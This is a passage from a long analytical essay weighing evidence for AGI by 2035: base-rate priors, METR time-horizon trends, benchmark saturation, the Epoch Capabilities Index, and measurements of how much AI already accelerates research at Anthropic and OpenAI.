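Six years of quadrupling is a 4,000-fold increase, about twice what Davidson's cautious scenario allowed for the whole period to 2036. The estimate doesn't rise sharply, though, because fast growth in the past also adds failures. By Davidson's figures, there had been about 220 computation trials by 2020. Quadrupling every year adds about 46 more failures by 2026 and, if it continues, 68 more chances of success by 2035. There is good reason not to rely on this method alone, because it would give AGI no chance if computation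 stopped growing.

None of these calculations uses evidence about what AI can do or how fast it is improving. Davidson acknowledges this, and says that some people consider the missing evidence the most important. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also objects that the trials aren't alike, because better technology should make success more likely over time. Davidson had tested this by modelling AGI as a series of steps. The annual chance of AGI was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of his main model's. This result depends on not knowing how many steps are left.

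### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters who think they know which problems remain can get far lower probabilities. In an appendix, Davidson starts with the 20% chance of AGI by 2036 that Laplace's rule gave in 2020, and supposes that three independent problems remain, each with a 20% chance of being solved by then. The chance of solving all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. It would be the same if researchers had already solved 997 out of 1,000 problems, because under independence those successes are no evidence about the last three. Davidson uses the example to show how strong an assumption independence is.

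The best-known estimate of this kind is in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They require AI to be able to do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less, which is a high bar, close to HLMI. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

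| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
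| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the last five conditions multiply to 38%, so even someone certain about the technology would get only 38% with these figures. Small errors in the same direction also change the result substantially. Raising every probability by a quarter, up to a maximum of 100%, increases the combined probability from 0.4% to 2.5%.

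A critic commenting on the essay's forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, calls the method unreasonably conjunctive, meaning that it requires too many separate successes. He compares it to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average, as if all five had to be above average. The right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. In the same way, much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

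The critic also describes routes the list seems to neglect. Developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI in parallel, so it could gain experience quickly even if each copy learned no faster than a person. AI might also automate research before it could do physical work, and then help design robots for that work.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did not treat the steps as independent. Each probability assumes success at the earlier steps, and some would be far lower otherwise. They accept that AI could speed up AI research, but doubt that parallel copies would help as much with physical tasks, where an AI has to learn from what happens in the real world. They point out that self-driving cars have learned more slowly than human teenagers despite massive investment. In another reply, they argue that an AGI can't help build the chips needed to train it, though earlier, weaker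 systems could.

This answers the objection that the essay treats its conditions as independent, but not the objection that its list leaves out routes to AGI. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right total only if every condition is necessary. A 5% chance of reaching AGI by a route that skips one of the ten would alone be more than ten times the essay's total of 0.4%. An estimate that low therefore requires great confidence that no such route exists, which is hard to have about something nobody has invented. The list is more useful for showing how much has to go right before AI can do nearly all physical and mental work cheaply. Several of its conditions, such as cheap robots, matter much less for AI that only has to match top experts at desk work.

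### How much evidence would 90% take?

Many people feel that a claim as extraordinary as the arrival of transformative AI needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this was his first reaction, and he tries to work out what could justify that reaction. He concludes that there is usually some simple way of looking at a wild claim that makes it very unlikely. For example, most start-ups don't become the next Google, so a founder who expects theirs to must explain why it is different.

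One such argument is that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history. If humanity has 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the prior that any given one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is visibly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and the first programmable computers are less than a century old. Another argument is that the economy has grown by only a few per cent a year for 200 years. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. But growth accelerated over the longer run of history, and one projection of that acceleration puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

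Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous, relying partly on Davidson's report, which came from the organisation he then helped to run. But he was defending a chance of just over 10% by 2036, only slightly above Davidson's prior of 8%. Someone who is 90% confident that AGI will arrive by 2035 needs much stronger evidence.

A probability of 11% is odds of about 1 to 8, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Moving from 11% to 90% therefore requires evidence about 70 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't. With a prior of 2.4%, the evidence would have to be about 370 times as likely.

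People who are 90% confident that AGI won't arrive by 2035 start much closer to their conclusion. Even Laplace's rule, which gives a generous estimate of the chance of AGI, implies an 89% chance that it won't arrive by then. If they start from a prior of 2.4%, they could accept evidence that favoured AGI by more than four to one and still be 90% confident that it won't arrive. They need to show that the evidence from AI itself is no stronger than that.

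Evidence strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of 70 is common in everyday life. When a stranger tells you their birthday, the probability you assign to that date rises from about 1 in 365 to near certainty. Six independent observations, each twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't, would together provide a factor of 64. But evidence about AI is rarely independent. A single improvement in a new model might raise test scores, impress its developers and move forecasts earlier. Multiplying those signals as if they were independent would overstate the case for AGI. The same mistake with linked obstacles would understate it.

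## Measured capabilities and where the trends lead

Any case for moving far from those priors has to start with what AI systems can do now and how fast they are improving. Most tests report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is hard to relate to a job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead reports a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Many forecasts of early AGI rely on METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates.

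### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR added the 66 shortest tasks, which take 30 seconds or less, so that it could measure models from before 2023.

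METR then hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks under conditions similar to the models'. The data include more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

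Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt. Kwa and colleagues converted the scores to success or failure and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with an h of 100 minutes and a β of 0.86, the formula gives an 80% chance of completing a 20-minute task, so the model's 80% horizon is 20 minutes. Its chance of completing a 500-minute task is 20%. In METR's data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

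A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish several times faster, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. A 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's reliability can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

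### How fast horizons have grown

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate. But o3 was well above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

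METR revised its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The new set has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. The revision left the long-run doubling time unchanged but made recent progress look faster.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
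| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

People often describe the recent rate as a doubling every four months, which is close to the revised figure since 2023, but the figure since 2024 is nearer three months. Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper.

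The uncertainty about any single model is much larger. On the revised tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to just over 12. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had expected slower progress, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* acknowledges. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, and by February the best model was already most of the way to 15.

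In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and the best models now fail few of METR's tasks. Their estimates therefore depend on a handful of the longest tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. These estimates are also more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

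Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently off by as much as individuals differ from one another. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A 2.3-fold error is just over one doubling, so it would move a forecast by five to eight months.

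The second analysis raises a harder problem, with the time scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated the speed-up since 2023. But this can't explain the whole speed-up, because horizons also grew quickly above that range. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 passed five hours that November, which implies a doubling time of under four months.

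### Extrapolating to a year of work

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as about four hours. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about nine times to reach it. Counting from May 2026, AI would complete year-long tasks with 80% success by May 2029 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by August 2031 if it doubles every seven. Starting from three hours instead of four would delay these dates by two or three months.

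Both dates are well before the end of 2035. For the trend to miss that deadline, the doubling time would have to average about 13 months from now on, nearly twice the average since 2019.

The 50% horizon has so far grown faster than METR projected. Kwa and colleagues expected it to pass a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 167 hours in spring 2027 if it doubles every four months, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven.

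An exponential trend can still end without warning. METR finds that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks just like an exponential in its early part. METR notes that tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where such a curve would flatten. The data therefore show no slowdown so far, but we can't use them to predict how much longer the trend will last.

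*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, gives one reason to expect slower growth. It calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies have been raising the share of computing power they devote to it, and a share can't keep growing quickly once it is large. Even so, the commentary gives a median of three years to AGI. At the threefold rate, horizons would double about every seven and a half months and still reach year-long tasks before the end of 2031.

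### From test tasks to real work

Most people who doubt that AGI will arrive by 2035 can accept these calculations and still argue that a year-long horizon on METR's tasks would not mean AI could do a year of someone's job.

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them just as fast. This is good evidence that progress on messy work hasn't stalled, but weaker evidence about real jobs, because even the messiest tasks had to be tidy enough for a program to score.

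The people METR timed were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real changes to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes.

Automatic scoring also overstates what the models can do. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real problems from open-source software projects, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 70 days. But human maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, for poor code quality or broken conventions, according to the news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

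AI may also be better at software than at most other work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though often with poorer data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is 1,000 times shorter than in software, that field is about ten doublings behind, or almost six years at seven months per doubling.

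Even within software, a different set of tasks can give a different horizon. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of results on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, found a doubling time of about five months but horizons almost four times as long as METR's. The paper states that it has no ground truth, because language models estimated how long people would take.

METR has begun to test work that programs can't easily score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports results on much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. One task was to design a new test of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse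 than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at hard-to-score work, however. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two ratings are too few to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The best evidence on real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed tasks that its researchers gave them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that required monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those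 that required writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Those percentages look very different from METR's chart. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while test scores would predict 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

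A large gap matters less than it seems if real-world horizons are doubling at METR's rate. The table below shows, for each starting point, when AI would complete year-long tasks with 80% success.

| Doubling time | Starting from METR's tasks (4 hours, May 2026) | Starting from work at OpenAI (16 minutes, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 4 months | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 |
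| 7 months | August 2031 | Spring 2034 |
| 12 months | Spring 2035 | 2039 |

From OpenAI's 16 minutes, the horizon needs to double at least every eight and a half months to reach a working year by the end of 2035. Whether it is doing so depends on the success rate we use. If we apply METR's curve to OpenAI's figures and treat the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long, the 50% horizon was about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, which would reach a working year in late 2030. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every year and a half and wouldn't reach a working year until the 2040s.

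These are rough calculations from four percentages, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. But they agree with Naam's estimate of 16 minutes and suggest a reason for the slow growth Naam found. Agents improved most on the long tasks they used to fail, and less on short ones. That could happen if agents fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request or a broken tool. Naam adjusted for such failures and says this doesn't change the conclusions much.

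According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the figures, OpenAI warns that its researchers may also have assigned the agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder problems, and overstate it if they learned which problems to avoid.

The Remote Labor Index, launched by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. Human judges compared each AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best AI at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to current models. It still shows that measures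 of AI capability can differ widely, since the best models at the time could complete software tasks of two hours or more about half the time.

There is no agreed time horizon at which AI could do a person's job. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because its test tasks require little background knowledge, come mainly from software and rarely involve other people. Some jobs may need far less than a year-long horizon. Someone who answers customers' questions does thousands of short tasks a year, and METR wouldn't count these as one long task because many people could share them. That job requires a short horizon but a success rate well above 80%, and METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure horizons at 99%. A scientist who spends three years on a poorly defined problem may need abilities that a time horizon doesn't measure.

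### When models outgrow a test

METR's difficulty measuring horizons above 16 hours is an example of saturation, which happens when the best models score so highly on a benchmark (a standard test) that it no longer distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

Saturation shows that models can now do a benchmark's tasks under test conditions. This is real progress if the tasks were hard and the answers hadn't leaked into the training data. It doesn't show that AI has mastered the broader skill the benchmark is named after. A model can get top marks on a law exam and still be unable to run a case, because running a case involves working out which questions need answering.

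The speed of saturation can also mislead. Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, kept only questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Scores therefore start near zero, even if those models could answer many similar questions that the makers threw out. Later models with different weaknesses will score higher even if they are no better overall, so part of the early rise comes from this selection.

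AI may still be improving when its test scores level off near the maximum. A model that gets 97% on a test may be slightly better than one that gets 95%, or it may be much better, with its score limited by a few badly written questions. Researchers need harder tests to find out which.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way around saturation is to combine many benchmarks, as the research group Epoch AI does in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts models on a single scale. The index assumes that each model has one overall ability and each benchmark has its own difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two, along an S-shaped curve like METR's. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the published scores. It can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long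 as models in between were tested on the benchmarks used for both. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones continue to separate the best models.

Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The new record was above the earlier trend, so the index shows no sign of a slowdown up to that point.

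Points on the index have no natural meaning, but forecasters can roughly convert them into time horizons. Naam reports that, among the models METR has measured, five points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, this means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. That matches METR's rate since 2023, but the confirmation is only partly independent because the conversion comes from METR's own measurements. Forecasters also use the conversion to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours applied a similar one to Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

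The conversion becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the record would be about 300 by the end of 2035. Nobody knows what a model with that score could do, and nobody has identified a score that corresponds to AGI. A single score also hides weaknesses, because a model can gain points from mathematics and coding while remaining poor at skills that few benchmarks cover.

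Epoch AI looked for weaknesses of this kind by giving six models real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

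## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The trends in capability come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI now speeds up that research, past rates of progress understate future ones. If the pace doubled, the nine years to the end of 2035 would bring as much progress as 18 years at the old pace, and if it tripled, as much as 27. The pace could also keep rising, since better AI would speed up research further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research produces in months what would take many years at the current rate.

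Forecasters can easily count the same speed-up twice. If AI was already helping researchers in 2025 and 2026, part of its effect is already in recent trends, such as the doubling of time horizons every three months since 2024. Someone who extends that trend should add only the speed-up still to come.

### Trials with developers

The best-designed study is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on those tasks than on the ones they did without AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

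Today's AI is far better than the tools in that trial, so we can no longer use the result to judge whether AI speeds up programmers. The trial is still good evidence that self-reports can be unreliable, because skilled programmers were wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down.

A later METR study found that AI made developers 4% to 20% faster. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join a study that made them do some tasks without it. This bias will grow as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to give it up. Neither study covered researchers at AI companies, who have stronger unreleased models and far larger computing budgets.

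### What company staff report

Surveys inside the companies give much higher figures. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the average speed-up in coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. In October, staff using its best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

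Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

The rise in these figures may be more informative than their level. If staff always overestimate their speed-up by the same factor, the growth from one survey to the next is still real. But they may exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic about the models, and nobody has measured whether they do.

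OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research division about what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. If a team can do as well with agents and 60% of its people as with everyone and no agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 divided by 0.6). Someone whom AI made 12 times as productive should be willing to give up more than 90% of the team. The two companies' staff use different models, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to give lower figures when they have to imagine giving something up to keep the help.

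### Code written and research led by AI

Counts of activity don't rely on self-reports, but they don't show how much progress the activity produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and useful work can hardly have grown that fast.

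The amount of code may still be evidence of higher productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, under human supervision, in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That is a long extrapolation from a few months of data, particularly as Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

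OpenAI reports that the average amount of agent work per researcher each day rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used about $23,000 or more. By mid-October, over two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as measures like these.

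People still supply most of the important ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's safety researchers and those who refine models after their initial training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in the initial training had worked out some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them said that Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought that people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

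### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Suppose a research project takes ten days. The researcher spends four days writing code, waits four days for the experiment to run on the company's chips, and spends two days deciding what to try and interpreting the result. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up only the coding.

| Speed of coding | Days coding | Days running the experiment | Days of judgement | Total | Speed of research |
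|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 1x |
| 2x | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1.25x |
| 4x | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1.4x |
| 12x | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 6.3 | 1.6x |
| Instant | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.7x |

Raising the coding speed-up from 4x to 12x saves less than a day, and even instant coding leaves six days of other work. Similarly, *My picture of the present in AI* earlier estimated a 1.6x speed-up in engineering but only about 1.15x in overall AI progress.

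Researchers can partly get around this limit by changing how they work. When code takes little effort to write, they can test ten ideas at once instead of choosing one, although this requires more chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

A formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt allows for this kind of adjustment. It makes progress in AI software proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by people and AI, and compute means the computing power available for research. If compute stays the same, doubling effective labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress 2.1 times as fast. Under this formula, the 1.7-fold gain in labour from the OpenAI survey would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

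Unlike the ten-day example, the formula has no upper limit, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce chips. Better planning of experiments can do that to some extent, but probably not indefinitely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast a company's models improve is another way to find out whether AI is speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, did this with unusual access to Anthropic's data. While working on it from 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, headcounts, spending on agents, and records of training computation and research efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

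The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR then considered this alongside the interviews and other internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Most METR staff on the project shared this view, though they disagreed among themselves and remained very uncertain.

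The result depends heavily on which models METR included. Anthropic had reported 1.7x shortly before, and METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including every developer's models gives 1.4x. One possible reason for the lower 1.4x figure is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the rise since then look too steep.

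2x could be too high for other reasons. METR notes that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of the acceleration visible in public data was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the whole field. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so 2x could also be too low.

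METR looked for anything likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, including shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant obstacle. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

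### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, employees would have to become about 2.6 times as productive to speed up progress that much if compute stayed the same.

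Anthropic may also have increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which METR's finding about training doesn't rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, so a sensible company would give them about three times as many chips.

Under Greenblatt's formula, 55% of the resulting progress would come from labour and 45% from compute, so Tadepalli divides METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. On that split, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.4. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

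Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. The calculation also assumes that each additional chip costs the company the same as the last, which Tadepalli accepts is probably false. If the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, Anthropic would have bought fewer chips and AI's share would return to 80%.

The split matters for 2035 because a company can increase its research compute this quickly for nine years only if it keeps finding the money and chips, while AI assistance could keep improving even after spending levels off. But the two causes are hard to separate completely. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic needed more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive.

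### What an outside reader can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the removed material, and many of them did. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

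Outsiders can check the scores of released models, but the acceleration is less clear in those scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds METR's conclusion convincing, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included. If Anthropic releases these models or their successors, outside testers can check whether the scores hold up. Claude Fable 5.2 set an above-trend record four days after METR's report, which is an early sign that they may.

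Anthropic's public statements have been less informative than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

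Some evidence also comes from a second company, OpenAI, which in late November published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but then improved greatly by GPT-6.2 and again in the next internal model. These figures cover only the first stage of training and don't show what caused the improvement. Toby Ord suspects that the pattern comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

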